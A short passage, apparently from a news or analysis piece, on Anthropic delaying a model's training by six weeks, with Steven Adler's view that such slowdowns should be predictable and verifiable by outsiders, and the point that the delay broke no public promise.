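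In Nolan's earlier report, Steven Adler called the August pauses "a good first step", but he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. Under version 3.0, nobody outside Anthropic could have known that it would delay its next model by six weeks. Anthropic would not have broken any public promise if it had started training in November as planned.
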